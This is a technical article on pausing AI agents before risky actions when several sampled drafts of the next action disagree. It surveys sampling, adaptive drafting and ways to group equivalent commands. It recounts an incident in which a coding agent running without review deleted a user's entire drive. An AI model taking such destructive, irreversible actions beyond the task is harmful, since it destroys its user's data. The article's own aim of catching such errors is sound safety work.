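# Disagreement among sampled action plans as a warning sign before an AI agent acts

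## What it means for an agent to disagree with itself

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads the situation, chooses an action such as running a command, and sees the result. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent in the same situation can choose different actions each time. Researchers have proposed using that variation as a warning sign. Before the agent acts, the model drafts several possible actions and a program compares them. If the drafts match, the agent goes ahead; otherwise, it investigates further, asks a question or hands the decision to a person.

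Disagreement here means that a model's drafts differ from one another. It does not require a second model or any inner conflict within the model, and it does not show which draft is wrong. The method assumes that, on average, a model is more likely to be about to make a mistake when its drafts disagree.

### The agent loop and the moment before execution

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop run by Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. The agent assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a shell command. The agent executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message, and a single request can take hundreds of rounds. Tool calls can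 modify the machine on which the agent runs, and their results stay in the prompt, where they influence every later choice.

After the model writes an action and before the agent executes it, the action is only text. The agent can discard it, wasting only the tokens, or ask the model for another from exactly the same prompt. Once the command has run, the agent can still query the model again, but the machine has changed. This hardly matters for many actions. A useless search wastes a few seconds, and a developer can revert a bad edit to a file under version control. It matters for actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting data that has no backup.

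In late 2025 a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, lost a whole disk partition in this way. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the user reported that the agent was trying to clear a project cache and ran a command that deleted the entire D: drive instead of the intended folder; recovery largely failed. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), describes the user as a photographer and non-developer. A press account in the AI Incident Database adds that he was running Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent execute commands without user input, so nobody reviewed the command before it ran. Nobody knows whether five drafts of that command would have differed; the model might have written the same wrong path every time.

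In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) describe the general worry that agents make mistakes early, confidently and irreversibly, before a system-level checker can catch them. Sampling plans addresses the irreversibility because it happens before the agent acts, but it helps much less with confident mistakes, since a model that strongly favours a wrong action will mostly repeat it across samples.

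Consider a smaller case of the same kind. An administrator asks an agent to free disk space on a server that has almost run out. The agent has a shell and permission to delete files. Instead of executing the first command that the model writes, it draws five from the same prompt:

1. `rm -rf /var/cache/reports`
2. `du -sh /var/*`
3. `rm -rf /var/cache/reports/`
4. `df -h`
5. `find /var/cache/reports -delete`

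Commands 1, 3 and 5 delete a cache, a directory of files that a program keeps for speed and should be able to rebuild. Commands 2 and 4 only measure disk use. `du` lists how much space each directory takes up, and `df` shows how full each disk is. If the directory holds only rebuildable files, the administrator wants it deleted, and measuring first wastes a few seconds. But if another program has been storing finished reports there, the deletion destroys them. An agent that samples only one command runs it, and the administrator never learns that the same model, given the same prompt, might have measured disk use first.

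### Why one prompt yields different actions

A language model does not produce a command in one piece. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. That token joins the text, and the computation starts again for the next. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens. With a score z_i for token i and a temperature T, the probability of that token is

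p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose the disk command could start with only two tokens, `rm` with a score of 2 and `du` with a score of 1. At T = 1 the model writes `rm` 73% of the time and `du` 27%. At T = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at T = 2 it is 62 to 38. This one draw determines whether the command deletes files or measures their disk usage, because the tokens that follow give the path to act on.

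At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory removes randomness. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, points out that commercial model services still return varying answers at that setting. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, attribute this to floating-point precision, parallel computation, hardware-specific optimisations and the batching of requests. Temperature 0 also hides information that a warning system needs, because the model writes the same token whether that token's probability is 73% or 99%.

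Small differences between runs grow because the model conditions each token on all the text before it. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues with automated tests. For the model DeepSWE-preview in one of their two agent programs, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Outcomes also varied. In the other program at temperature 1.0, the same model solved 52.9% of the issues at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five.

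In an example chosen by Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs diverged first in their text and then in their actions. The model Qwen3-32B tackled the same issue in the web framework Django twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens were identical. At token 94, one run continued with a plan to search for a particular class and the other with a plan to check the source code. In its first tool call, the first run searched a single file whose path the model had assumed, while the second searched the directory. The first run ended in a patch at the wrong place that broke the program's syntax, and the second in a correct fix. An agent that had drafted both commands before running either could have seen the difference, but it would have looked harmless because both commands only read files.

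From the second step on, those two runs had different search results in their prompts. Any later difference between them therefore combines the model's variation with the consequences of what it had already done. This problem distinguishes two ways of looking for disagreement. Whole-run repeats execute the entire task several times from the same start and compare the runs. Step-level sampling draws several drafts from one prompt before the agent executes any of them. Whole-run repeats can show that an agent is unreliable on a task, but on a live server each repeat would carry out the deletion that the check is supposed to prevent.

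### From ensembles to self-consistency

Researchers used disagreement to measure ignorance long before language models wrote commands. *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) studied an algorithm that trains a committee of learners on the same data, then queries the example on which they disagree most. Disagreement guided learning by identifying the example whose answer was worth obtaining.

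Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, applied the idea to the predictions of neural networks. They trained several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points and averaged the predicted probabilities. Training on the same data leads the networks to similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers can differ on unfamiliar ones. When networks trained on handwritten digits were shown images of letters, the averaged prediction became more uncertain as more networks were added. The paper also suggests relying on the prediction only when its confidence is above a chosen level, and otherwise turning to a human or a simpler model. The results include an early example of the method's main weakness, which is that the networks can agree on a wrong answer. They agreed most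 on the letter I, which resembles the digit 1.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described a "self-ensemble", which avoids the expense of training several large language models and combining their answers. They had one model answer the same question many times at a temperature above 0, writing out its reasoning each time, and took the most common final answer regardless of the reasoning. The rationale is that many lines of thought lead to the right answer, while faulty ones are less likely to reach the same wrong answer. With 40 samples per question, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on a benchmark of school mathematics rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

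A self-ensemble measures less than an ensemble does. The survey by Lin and colleagues gives the standard decomposition, in which entropy, a number for how widely probability is spread, has two parts:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models.

If two networks each split 50 to 50 between deleting and measuring, all the entropy in their average lies within the models. If one gives all its probability to deleting and the other gives all of it to measuring, the average is still 50 to 50, but all the entropy comes from the difference between them. A single deployed model has no second network to differ from, so the between-model part is always zero, even where the model lacks information that another has. Five drafts from one model therefore show how that model's own probabilities are spread, but they cannot show that a differently trained model would have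 produced something else.

The spread also doesn't show why the plans differ. The five disk commands may differ because the request is ambiguous (perhaps the administrator wanted a proposal before any deletion) or because the prompt doesn't specify what the cache directory contains. Lin and colleagues match ambiguity with asking a clarifying question, and missing knowledge with looking the fact up or deferring to someone else. A single disagreement score isn't enough for an agent to choose among these responses.

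### Voting and warning

Wang and colleagues used the vote to get better answers. In additional studies, they found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer was highly correlated with accuracy, and they suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence.

A vote returns the most common answer but not how many samples agreed on it. One of the test questions asks how far a cyclist rode between two stops, and the right answer is 25 miles. If three of five samples give 25 and two give 40, the vote returns 25, just as it would if all five gave 25. A warning based on disagreement also uses the size of the majority, so a three-to-two split is a reason not to trust the result yet.

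The distinction matters for an agent because a vote always ends in an action. With the disk commands, a vote would select one and run it, however narrow the majority, while a warning could stop the agent from running any of the five. A vote fails whenever the most common draft is bad. A warning fails silently when nearly all the drafts share the same mistake, and it produces a false alarm when they differ but the agent would have done well anyway.

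In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) applies this distinction to agents, treating repeated runs as an implicit ensemble and contrasting agreement as an "aggregator" with agreement as a "filter". For three of the four models tested, filtering raised accuracy far more than voting did. Those experiments repeated whole runs, which had final answers to compare. Drafts of a next action are harder to match because differently worded commands can do the same thing. Semantic entropy addresses this by grouping equivalent drafts and measuring the spread over the groups.

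### Judging a warning signal

Research on such signals often uses three measures, which assess different aspects of performance. One is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For example, ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. If the failure has the higher risk score in 75 of them and there are no ties, the AUROC is 0.75.

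Coverage is the share of cases in which the agent acts instead of abstaining. An agent that acts in 60 cases out of 100 and pauses in the other 40 has a coverage of 60%. This figure means little without the error rate among those 60 cases, because an agent can usually lower its error rate by pausing more often, and can avoid errors entirely by never acting.

Calibration is the match between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. A system is calibrated at the 80% level if, out of 50 actions it gives an 80% chance of success, 40 succeed. Lin and colleagues note that calibration alone does not make a signal useful. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% before every action is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its reports can't help decide when to pause. A signal can also rank actions perfectly while being badly calibrated, for example if it gives every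 success a score of 0.52 and every failure 0.51.

Multiplying calibrated estimates for single steps does not necessarily give a calibrated estimate for the whole task. Lin and colleagues show this with a two-step task that depends on a single coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each step has a true success rate of one half, and so does the task, but the product of the two estimates is one quarter. If one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the product is still one quarter, but the task never succeeds.

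Two other signals are available before execution, and both need fewer model calls than generating a set of drafts. Verbalized confidence is a probability or rating that the model gives when asked how sure it is. A critique pass uses one more model call to assess whether a draft action is sound.

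## Drawing the draft actions: what to sample, how often and at what cost

### Sampling one step or repeating the whole run

Drafting a single step doesn't change the server, but repeating a whole run carries out the agent's actions each time. To do these runs before the real task, an operator has to use a sandbox (a copy of the system where damage does not matter) or restrict the agent to tools that only read. In Mehta's main experiments, the agent could only search a fixed set of documents, retrieve one and submit an answer, so ten runs on the same question changed nothing. Ten trial runs of the disk clean-up would need ten copies of the server, and the copies would have to be accurate. If they left out the program that stores its finished reports in the cache directory, all ten runs would look successful.

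Repeating whole runs provides finished results to compare. But the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that disagreement among whole runs shows that committing to an answer is risky, not which intermediate decision caused the instability. When draft actions disagree, the decision at issue is known because all the drafts are for the same step.

Sampling only the next action may reveal little about how the task will end. When Mehta compared only the second actions of repeated runs, their agreement predicted whether the majority's final answer was right with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60, depending on the model, which is close to guessing. This was not a test of step-level sampling, because the runs' prompts could already have differed by the second action. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that disagreement over the next action predicts failure of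 the whole task.

### What to redraw

Many agents write some reasoning before they name an action. A program can keep that reasoning and resample only the action, which takes few tokens, or discard both and start again from the prompt.

*State-OPD* (2026), a paper on training small agents, compares sampling actions from the same reasoning with sampling new reasoning each time. It tested Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. At each of 1,615 points in the model's runs, the researchers sampled 16 responses with the original reasoning and 16 with new reasoning, all at temperature 1.0, without executing any of the extra actions. The 16 responses contained only one distinct action at 88.5% of the points with the original reasoning and at 44.3% with new reasoning.

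Suppose the reasoning in the disk example ends with "the cache can be rebuilt, so I will delete it". Almost every action sampled after that will be a deletion, and sixteen identical commands show only that the model follows a conclusion it has already written down. To find out whether the model would reach that conclusion again, the program has to resample the reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Thought Branches* that a reasoning model defines a distribution over many chains of thought, so a single chain isn't enough to explain what the model decided.

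The ALFWorld experiment tested one small model and measured how varied its commands were, not whether that variety exposed mistakes. Two commands counted as distinct if they differed in anything other than capitalization or surrounding spaces.

A program that samples new reasoning with each draft action should still compare only the actions. Two chains of reasoning rarely match word for word, so comparing whole responses would show disagreement almost everywhere. *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) describes software agents that draw 16 candidates at each step and compare only the part of each that specifies the tool call.

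### Temperature and the settings that providers allow

A higher temperature adds more variety in some models than in others. Mehta ran 20 questions five times each at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. The average number of different action sequences rose from 1.0 at temperature 0 to 2.2 at 0.7 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.3 to 3.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 1.4 to 1.6 for GPT-5. Accuracy changed by two points at most. The same amount of disagreement therefore means different things depending on the model and the temperature.

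The temperature setting can also fail silently. At temperature 0.7, Mehta's Gemini 3 Pro endpoint at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs, because it did not fully apply the temperature unless the request also set top_p below 1. Top_p limits sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total, so lowering it normally reduces variety. Here, setting it to 0.95 raised the average to 3.2 different sequences per ten runs. Without that fix, an agent's drafts on this endpoint would have agreed almost perfectly whether its actions were right or wrong. A developer can guard against this by first drawing drafts for a prompt that has several equally good answers and checking that they differ.

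Some recent reasoning models no longer let developers choose the temperature. According to LiteLLM, a software library for calling models, OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning efforts from "low" to "max", with no setting that turns reasoning off. OpenAI offers the effort "none" for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra but not for GPT-6.1 Sol. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, reports that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top_p when the effort is "none".

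Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 dropped temperature, top_p and top_k, which limits the draw to a fixed number of tokens, according to OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. OpenRouter ignores these settings if a request includes them, so a developer could set a temperature of 1.0 without realizing that it had no effect. TanStack's *Moving Sampling Options into modelOptions*, a guide for another software library, still shows code that passes a temperature to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that does not establish that the endpoint applies it.

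Drafts can still differ when the developer can't set the temperature, because the provider presumably still samples at some temperature and new reasoning can lead to a new action. The developer can't increase this variety, though, and has to measure how much there is. Turning reasoning off restores control of the temperature, but the drafts then come from a model configured differently from the one that will act.

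### What a handful of drafts can show

Suppose the model would delete the cache in 90% of drafts and measure disk use first in the other 10%. The chance that at least one of k independent drafts measures first is 1 − 0.9^k. With three drafts it is 27%, so nearly three times out of four all three would delete the cache and show no disagreement. Reaching a 95% chance takes 29 drafts.

The agreement share, the fraction of drafts that match the most common one, is just as rough. Mehta bounds its error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share differs from the model's true share by no more than

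ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k)).

With three drafts (k = 3) and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.78, which Mehta calls vacuous. Even if all three drafts match, the true share could be as low as 0.22. Halving the margin takes four times as many drafts.

| Drafts | Chance of seeing an action that the model writes 10% of the time | Margin for one fixed action | Margin across five possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
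| 3 | 27% | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The last column corrects a gap in Mehta's printed proof. The proof applies the inequality to one fixed action, the one the model is most likely to choose, but the agreement share is calculated for whichever action came up most often in the sample. Taking the largest of several noisy counts biases the share upwards. For example, if the model deletes and measures equally often, the true share is 0.5. But at least two of any three drafts must match, so the observed share is either two-thirds or 1, and it averages 0.75.

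One fix is to make the bound hold for every possible action at once. With m possible actions, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2m/δ), which gives the larger margins in the table. This suits an agent that picks from a short menu, but not one with a shell, which can write an unlimited number of commands. The program can instead take the action from the first draft and count how many of the next k drafts match it. Since the action is fixed before the counting starts, the original margin applies.

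*Forking Fast* (2026) describes similar noise in practice. The method restarts a model's text from successive points and records how often each final answer follows. With few restarts, the estimates fluctuate. With hundreds, they form a smooth curve, except at "forking points", where the likely answer changes sharply. The paper proposes a statistical model that approximates this curve from fewer samples.

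These margins assume that the drafts are independent given the prompt. Mehta ensured this by making separate calls with fresh random seeds and using tools that store nothing between runs. The drafts would not be independent if earlier runs had modified a database that later runs used. Step-level sampling avoids that problem because the agent executes nothing between drafts. But if a program asks for five options in a single response, the drafts are not independent, because the model writes each option with the earlier ones in its context.

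### TrACE: more drafts only where they differ

Drawing twenty drafts before every action would waste most of them on routine steps. Adaptive sampling starts with a few drafts and adds more only if they disagree. Sethi (2026), in *Don't Overthink It*, describes a controller called TrACE that does this at each step of a task:

1. The model drafts two actions at temperature 0.7.
2. A program evens out capitals, spacing and final punctuation, then computes the agreement share.
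3. If the share is at least 75%, the agent executes the most common action.
4. Otherwise the model drafts one more action and the program recomputes the share, until it reaches 75% or the number of drafts reaches a cap of four or eight.
5. At the cap, the agent executes the most common action, whatever the share.

Because of the last rule, disagreement in TrACE leads to more drafts but never to a pause, so TrACE is not a warning system. To make it one, a developer would have to replace the final vote with a question or a handover.

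The 75% threshold is also cruder than it looks, because it limits TrACE to two, four or eight calls at a step. If the first two drafts match, the agent stops sampling. If they differ, a third can raise the share that match only to two-thirds, so the agent always makes a fourth. If fewer than three of those four match, the share cannot reach 75% until the eighth draft.

Two drafts are a weak test too. In the earlier example, the model started its command with `rm` 73% of the time and with `du` 27% of the time. Two drafts from that model would both start with `rm` 53% of the time, and the agent would then run the deletion without checking further.

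Sethi compared TrACE with a single draft at temperature 0 and with a majority vote over a fixed number of drafts. One test used 50 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The other used 30 tasks in MiniHouse, a text simulation written for the paper. In each task, the agent has to find an object and put it somewhere else. Sethi ran each MiniHouse task with three random seeds, for 90 attempts per method.

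| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Calls per problem | MiniHouse success | Calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 0.780 | 1.00 | 0.367 | 5.87 |
| Four drafts, majority vote | 0.820 | 4.00 | 0.367 | 24.67 |
| TrACE, cap of four | 0.820 | 2.68 | 0.367 | 15.07 |
| Eight drafts, majority vote | 0.840 | 8.00 | 0.367 | 46.93 |
| TrACE, cap of eight | 0.840 | 3.56 | 0.367 | 16.27 |

TrACE matched the accuracy of fixed sampling with 33% to 65% fewer calls. On the household tasks, though, fixed sampling was a poor baseline because it succeeded only as often as a single draft, which used roughly a third of the calls that TrACE made. (An appendix gives a success rate of 0.378 for every method except the single draft, which differs by one success in 90 attempts.) Sethi attributes the lack of improvement to the model's limited ability to follow multi-step plans. On GSM8K, eight drafts solved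 three more problems out of 50 than one draft did, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

These results all come from one three-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, in a compressed version running on an ordinary processor. Sethi says nobody has tested whether the savings carry over to larger models, and that the method may work less well where actions are open-ended, as in writing code.

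Sethi's reported test of different thresholds is also puzzling. With a cap of four drafts, thresholds of 75% and 100% should produce the same behavior, because under both the agent stops if the first two drafts match and otherwise continues to the cap. Yet Sethi reports that the agent reached the cap on almost every step when unanimity was required, which does not follow from the algorithm as described.

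### Evidence from larger models

No replication of TrACE on a larger model appears to have been published. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, using web-browsing agents built mainly on gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model than Sethi's. At each step the model drafted several actions, a second model grouped those with the same meaning, and the agent executed an action from the largest group.

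On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, success rose from 38.8% with one draft to 42.4% with five and 43.2% with ten, then levelled off at 43.0% with twenty. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites, success fell steadily from 22.6% with one draft to 15.1% with twenty. Lee and colleagues think this is probably because votes split between differently worded versions of the same action, despite the grouping.

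The same experiments support the premise behind adaptive sampling. With ten drafts per step on WebArena-Lite, the drafts were unanimous at about 40% of steps and widely spread at about half. Lee and colleagues used this in a method, CATTS, which always draws the same number of drafts but makes another model call to choose among them only when they are split. With five drafts, CATTS succeeded on 47.9% of the WebArena-Lite tasks, against 42.4% for a plain vote. The 47.9% comes from the best of several thresholds tried on the same tasks, and the average over all thresholds was 45.6%. With Qwen3.5-122B, CATTS raised the success rate from 34.5% under a plain vote to 40.6%, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 42.2% to 44.0%.

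So disagreement can be useful in larger models, but CATTS does not show that two drafts are enough to detect it. At its best setting on WebArena-Lite, CATTS used 405,000 tokens per task, only 12% fewer than a five-draft vote (460,000) and about four times as many as a single draft (96,000).

Other adaptive methods use different signals to decide when to draw more samples. *Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a small controller that samples more answers to a question when those answers vary more. *State-OPD* uses the average token entropy of a single response. When the researchers drew six extra responses at each of the half of steps with the highest entropy, they found 49% of the alternative actions seen in the full set of 16, compared with 31% when they chose steps at random. An agent could use this entropy to decide when to draw a second draft, but only if the provider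 reveals token probabilities.

### Tokens and delay

The cost of extra drafts depends largely on the prompt. Lee and colleagues note that most of the tokens their agents consumed were input, because each call includes the web page and the task history. Five separate calls repeat all of that input. If the drafts are sampled in one batch, as in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, the server can process the shared prompt once. It still has to generate new reasoning for every draft, which is the expensive part for a model that reasons at length. Mehta estimates that running a whole question-answering task three times costs $0.03 to $0.15 in total, depending on the model.

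Fewer calls do not always mean a shorter wait. Drafts that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, but TrACE adds drafts one at a time after the first two, so with a cap of eight, a difficult step can require six more calls in sequence. TrACE was still much faster than fixed sampling in Sethi's tests. With a cap of eight, it took about 14 minutes to run the 30 household tasks, compared with 40 minutes for eight drafts at every step and 2.5 minutes for a single draft. But those tests ran on one processor, and a server that can run eight drafts at once might finish fixed sampling sooner than TrACE.

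An agent can also save calls by drawing extra drafts only when the first draft is an action that would be hard to reverse. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, five of which delete something. Drawing five drafts at every step takes 1,000 calls, while drawing four extra drafts only before each deletion takes 220. A harmless first draft such as `du` then runs without delay.

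## Deciding which drafts are the same action and scoring the spread

Suppose the agent with the full disk samples five new drafts: `rm -r /var/cache/app` twice, `rm -rf /var/cache/app/` once and `du -sh /var/*` twice. A person would probably see two options, deleting the cache or measuring disk use. A character-by-character comparison gives three, because one deletion command has an extra flag and a trailing slash. Any disagreement score depends on a rule for which drafts count as the same action.

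Exact matching works for school mathematics, where correct solutions end in the same number, but it works poorly for commands because the same action can be written in different ways. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents*, give the example of `ls -ltr` and `ls -trl`, which do the same thing but don't match as text. They sampled five commands for each of a set of tasks in Bash, a common Linux command language, and in 86% of cases no single command won the vote. That figure includes cases where the commands would have done different things, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so it shows only that exact matching can fail very often.

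To fix this, they stopped counting votes and chose the draft whose tokens had the highest average probability. With ten samples from CodeLlama-34B, success on the Bash tasks was 30.0%, against 28.7% for voting and 27.1% for a single draft. These differences are within the variation between repeats. The method helps an agent choose a command, but it doesn't group the drafts, which a disagreement score requires.

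### Comparing the text

The easiest fix is to remove superficial differences, such as capitals and spacing, before comparing. TrACE does this, and *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar cleaning for the final answers of agents that search the web. This works for prose answers, but capitals and spacing can change what a command does. Linux treats `/var/cache/App` and `/var/cache/app` as different directories. The command `rm -rf /var/cache/app/*` deletes files inside the cache directory, while `rm -rf /var/cache/app/ *` deletes the cache directory itself and the files in whatever directory the agent is working in. A program that strips out spaces would treat these two commands as the same, but it would still treat `rm -r` and `rm -rf` as different because of the extra letter.

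Researchers developed semantic entropy for answers in ordinary language. A separate language model groups two answers together if it judges that each implies the other. This approach transfers poorly to function calls, in which an agent names a function and supplies its arguments. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tried it on calls written by Qwen2.5-7B. Entropy over the resulting groups predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.75 for entropy over exact text matches. They tested only one model this way, but the likely reason applies to other models too. Whether two calls are equivalent depends on their functions and arguments, and judging whether one sentence implies another does not check those.

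Comparing drafts by similarity of meaning can also miss important differences in program code. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) notes that changing `<` to `<=` can make a correct program wrong while barely changing its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a text's meaning.

### Comparing tool names and arguments

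A parser can convert a function call into an abstract syntax tree, which records the function's name and arguments but not the layout of the text. Ye and colleagues treat two calls as the same if they name the same function and give each named argument the same value, regardless of the order of the arguments. Under this rule, `transfer(to="Ann", amount=100)` matches `transfer(amount=100, to="Ann")`.

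Syntax-tree matching rarely merges calls that would do different things, but it can separate equivalent ones. One function in the test data calculates the area of a triangle and has an optional argument, `unit`, which defaults to "units". Leaving it out has the same effect as writing `unit="units"`, but the matching compares arguments as written, so it treats the two calls as different. It also treats "New York" and "NYC" as different.

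The method also helps less with shell commands. An agent usually passes a shell command as a single string, so the syntax tree of the call does not show what is inside it. A developer could add a second parser that treats a command's flags as an unordered set, which would merge `ls -ltr` with `ls -trl`. But order matters for some programs. `find /var/cache/app -name '*.tmp' -delete` deletes the temporary files in the cache, while `find /var/cache/app -delete -name '*.tmp'` deletes everything in it, because `find` works through its instructions from left to right. A safe rule therefore has to account for the conventions of each program.

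Ignoring the arguments altogether is simpler but riskier. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) samples complete tool calls but counts only the tool names when deciding where a search should explore alternatives. Under that rule, paying Ann 100 dollars and paying Bob 10,000 are the same action. The algorithm then takes one of the sampled calls to the chosen tool, so which payment goes through depends on the sample. If an agent's only tool is a shell, all five disk drafts count as identical. In tests on repeated runs in *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), matching arguments as well as names raised the average AUROC only from 0.794 to 0.811, but the benefit depends on the tools.

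### Comparing what code does

Two programs can look different and still compute the same thing. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they give the same output on all possible inputs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) approximates this check by running each candidate on a set of test inputs and grouping candidates with identical outputs. *Functional Clustering* has the model write the test inputs as well as the programs, then uses the largest group's share of the candidates as a confidence score. ClarifyGPT, a code-writing system, makes a similar comparison to decide when to ask the user a question.

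Grouping programs by their outputs wrongly merges different programs when no test input makes their outputs differ. For example, if the task is to count passengers older than 60, one program might test `age > 60` and another `age >= 60`. Their outputs match unless some passenger in the test data is exactly 60.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, look for such differences by symbolic execution. Instead of running a program on particular values, the checker represents the input by a symbol and records the conditions under which the program takes each path. For the passenger programs, it can compare "age above 60" with "age at least 60" and find that they differ at 60. The grouping works as follows:

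1. Each invalid program gets a group of its own.
2. The checker compares every pair of valid programs and looks for an input on which they behave differently.
3. If it finds none within 10 seconds, it treats the two programs as equivalent.
4. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, all three go into one group.

The time limit can cause wrong merges, since a pair that is too complicated to check counts as a match. The last step can then spread the mistake to other pairs. If the checker runs out of time on A and B and on B and C, it groups all three together even if it has found an input that separates A from C. Invalid programs can be wrongly separated instead. Five drafts that all fail to parse form five groups, the greatest possible spread, although none of them would do anything. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) instead records the type of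 error when a program crashes on a test input, so programs that fail in the same way can share a group. It also adds the distance between groups to the score, because two programs that differ on one input are more alike than two that differ on all of them.

Sharma and David sampled five programs for each of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench. For GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct on the easy problems, their uncertainty score had a correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests passed when programs were grouped symbolically, and −0.04 when they were grouped by textual implication. Weighting each draft equally instead of by its token probabilities changed the symbolic result only to −0.51, so most of the signal came from the grouping. The correlations were weaker for the other model, CodeGen-6B, at −0.24 and −0.31, and both models are now old.

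However, entropy weights the logarithm of each group's probability by that probability, and their printed formula for the score omits this weight. Their worked example has three wrong programs, each in its own group, with probabilities 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The printed formula gives 7.4, which they read as high uncertainty. The standard formula gives less than 0.01 bits, or near certainty. Without the weights, a four-to-one split of five drafts also scores as more uncertain than a three-to-two split. If the experiments used the printed formula, the correlations are for that score, not for semantic entropy.

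Grouping by behaviour is harder for an agent's actions than for self-contained programs. The agent can't run `rm` on the real server to find out whether it matches another command, so the comparison needs a copy of the server with the right files in it. If the copy lacks the directory `/var/cache/app`, `rm -rf /var/cache/app/` changes nothing and reports no error. A program that compared only the files left afterwards would then group that deletion with the read-only command `du`.

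### Distances between robot commands

A robot's next command is often a list of numbers, such as how far to move the arm in each direction. Two sampled commands will almost never match exactly, and counting close ones as the same doesn't divide them into clear groups. If movements within 1 cm of each other count as the same, then 0.8 cm matches both 0 cm and 1.6 cm, but 0 cm doesn't match 1.6 cm.

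Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Where It Matters*, avoid grouping and measure the distance between drafts. Their model takes a camera image and an instruction and draws K drafts, each a short sequence of movements. For movement j in direction d, the standard deviation across the drafts is

s_jd = √( Σ_k (a_kjd − ā_jd)² / (K − 1) ),

where a_kjd is the value in draft k and ā_jd is the average over the drafts. The uncertainty score is the average of s_jd over the directions and over the movements that the robot will execute before it plans again.

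The score covers only changes of position, so drafts that move the arm to the same place count as agreeing even if they rotate it differently. The score can also treat harmless variety as disagreement. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) points out that even in a successful run, a robot may generate very different movements for the same image. Suppose two of four drafts pass an obstacle 10 cm to the left and two pass it 10 cm to the right. The standard deviation is 11.5 cm, although all four would work. The paper proposes an entropy over the sampled movements instead. The entropy of a choice between two paths is at most one bit, however far apart they are, but an even split like this one would still register as disagreement.

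*VLA-FAIL* (2026) compares successive plans and needs only one sample at a time. The robot executes the first part of a plan and then makes a new one, so the unused part of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new plan. The score is the average absolute difference between the two plans over that overlap, adjusted for the robot's speed. Because the robot sees a new image before replanning, a sensible change of plan also raises the score. The method therefore smooths the score heavily over time and treats only repeated changes as a sign of failure.

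### Formulas for the spread

Once the drafts are in groups, the scores need only the group sizes. Let n drafts fall into m groups, with n_i drafts in group i, and let p_i = n_i / n. Three common scores are:

- agreement share = max_i p_i
- entropy = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i
- average pairwise agreement = Σ_i n_i(n_i − 1) / (n(n − 1))

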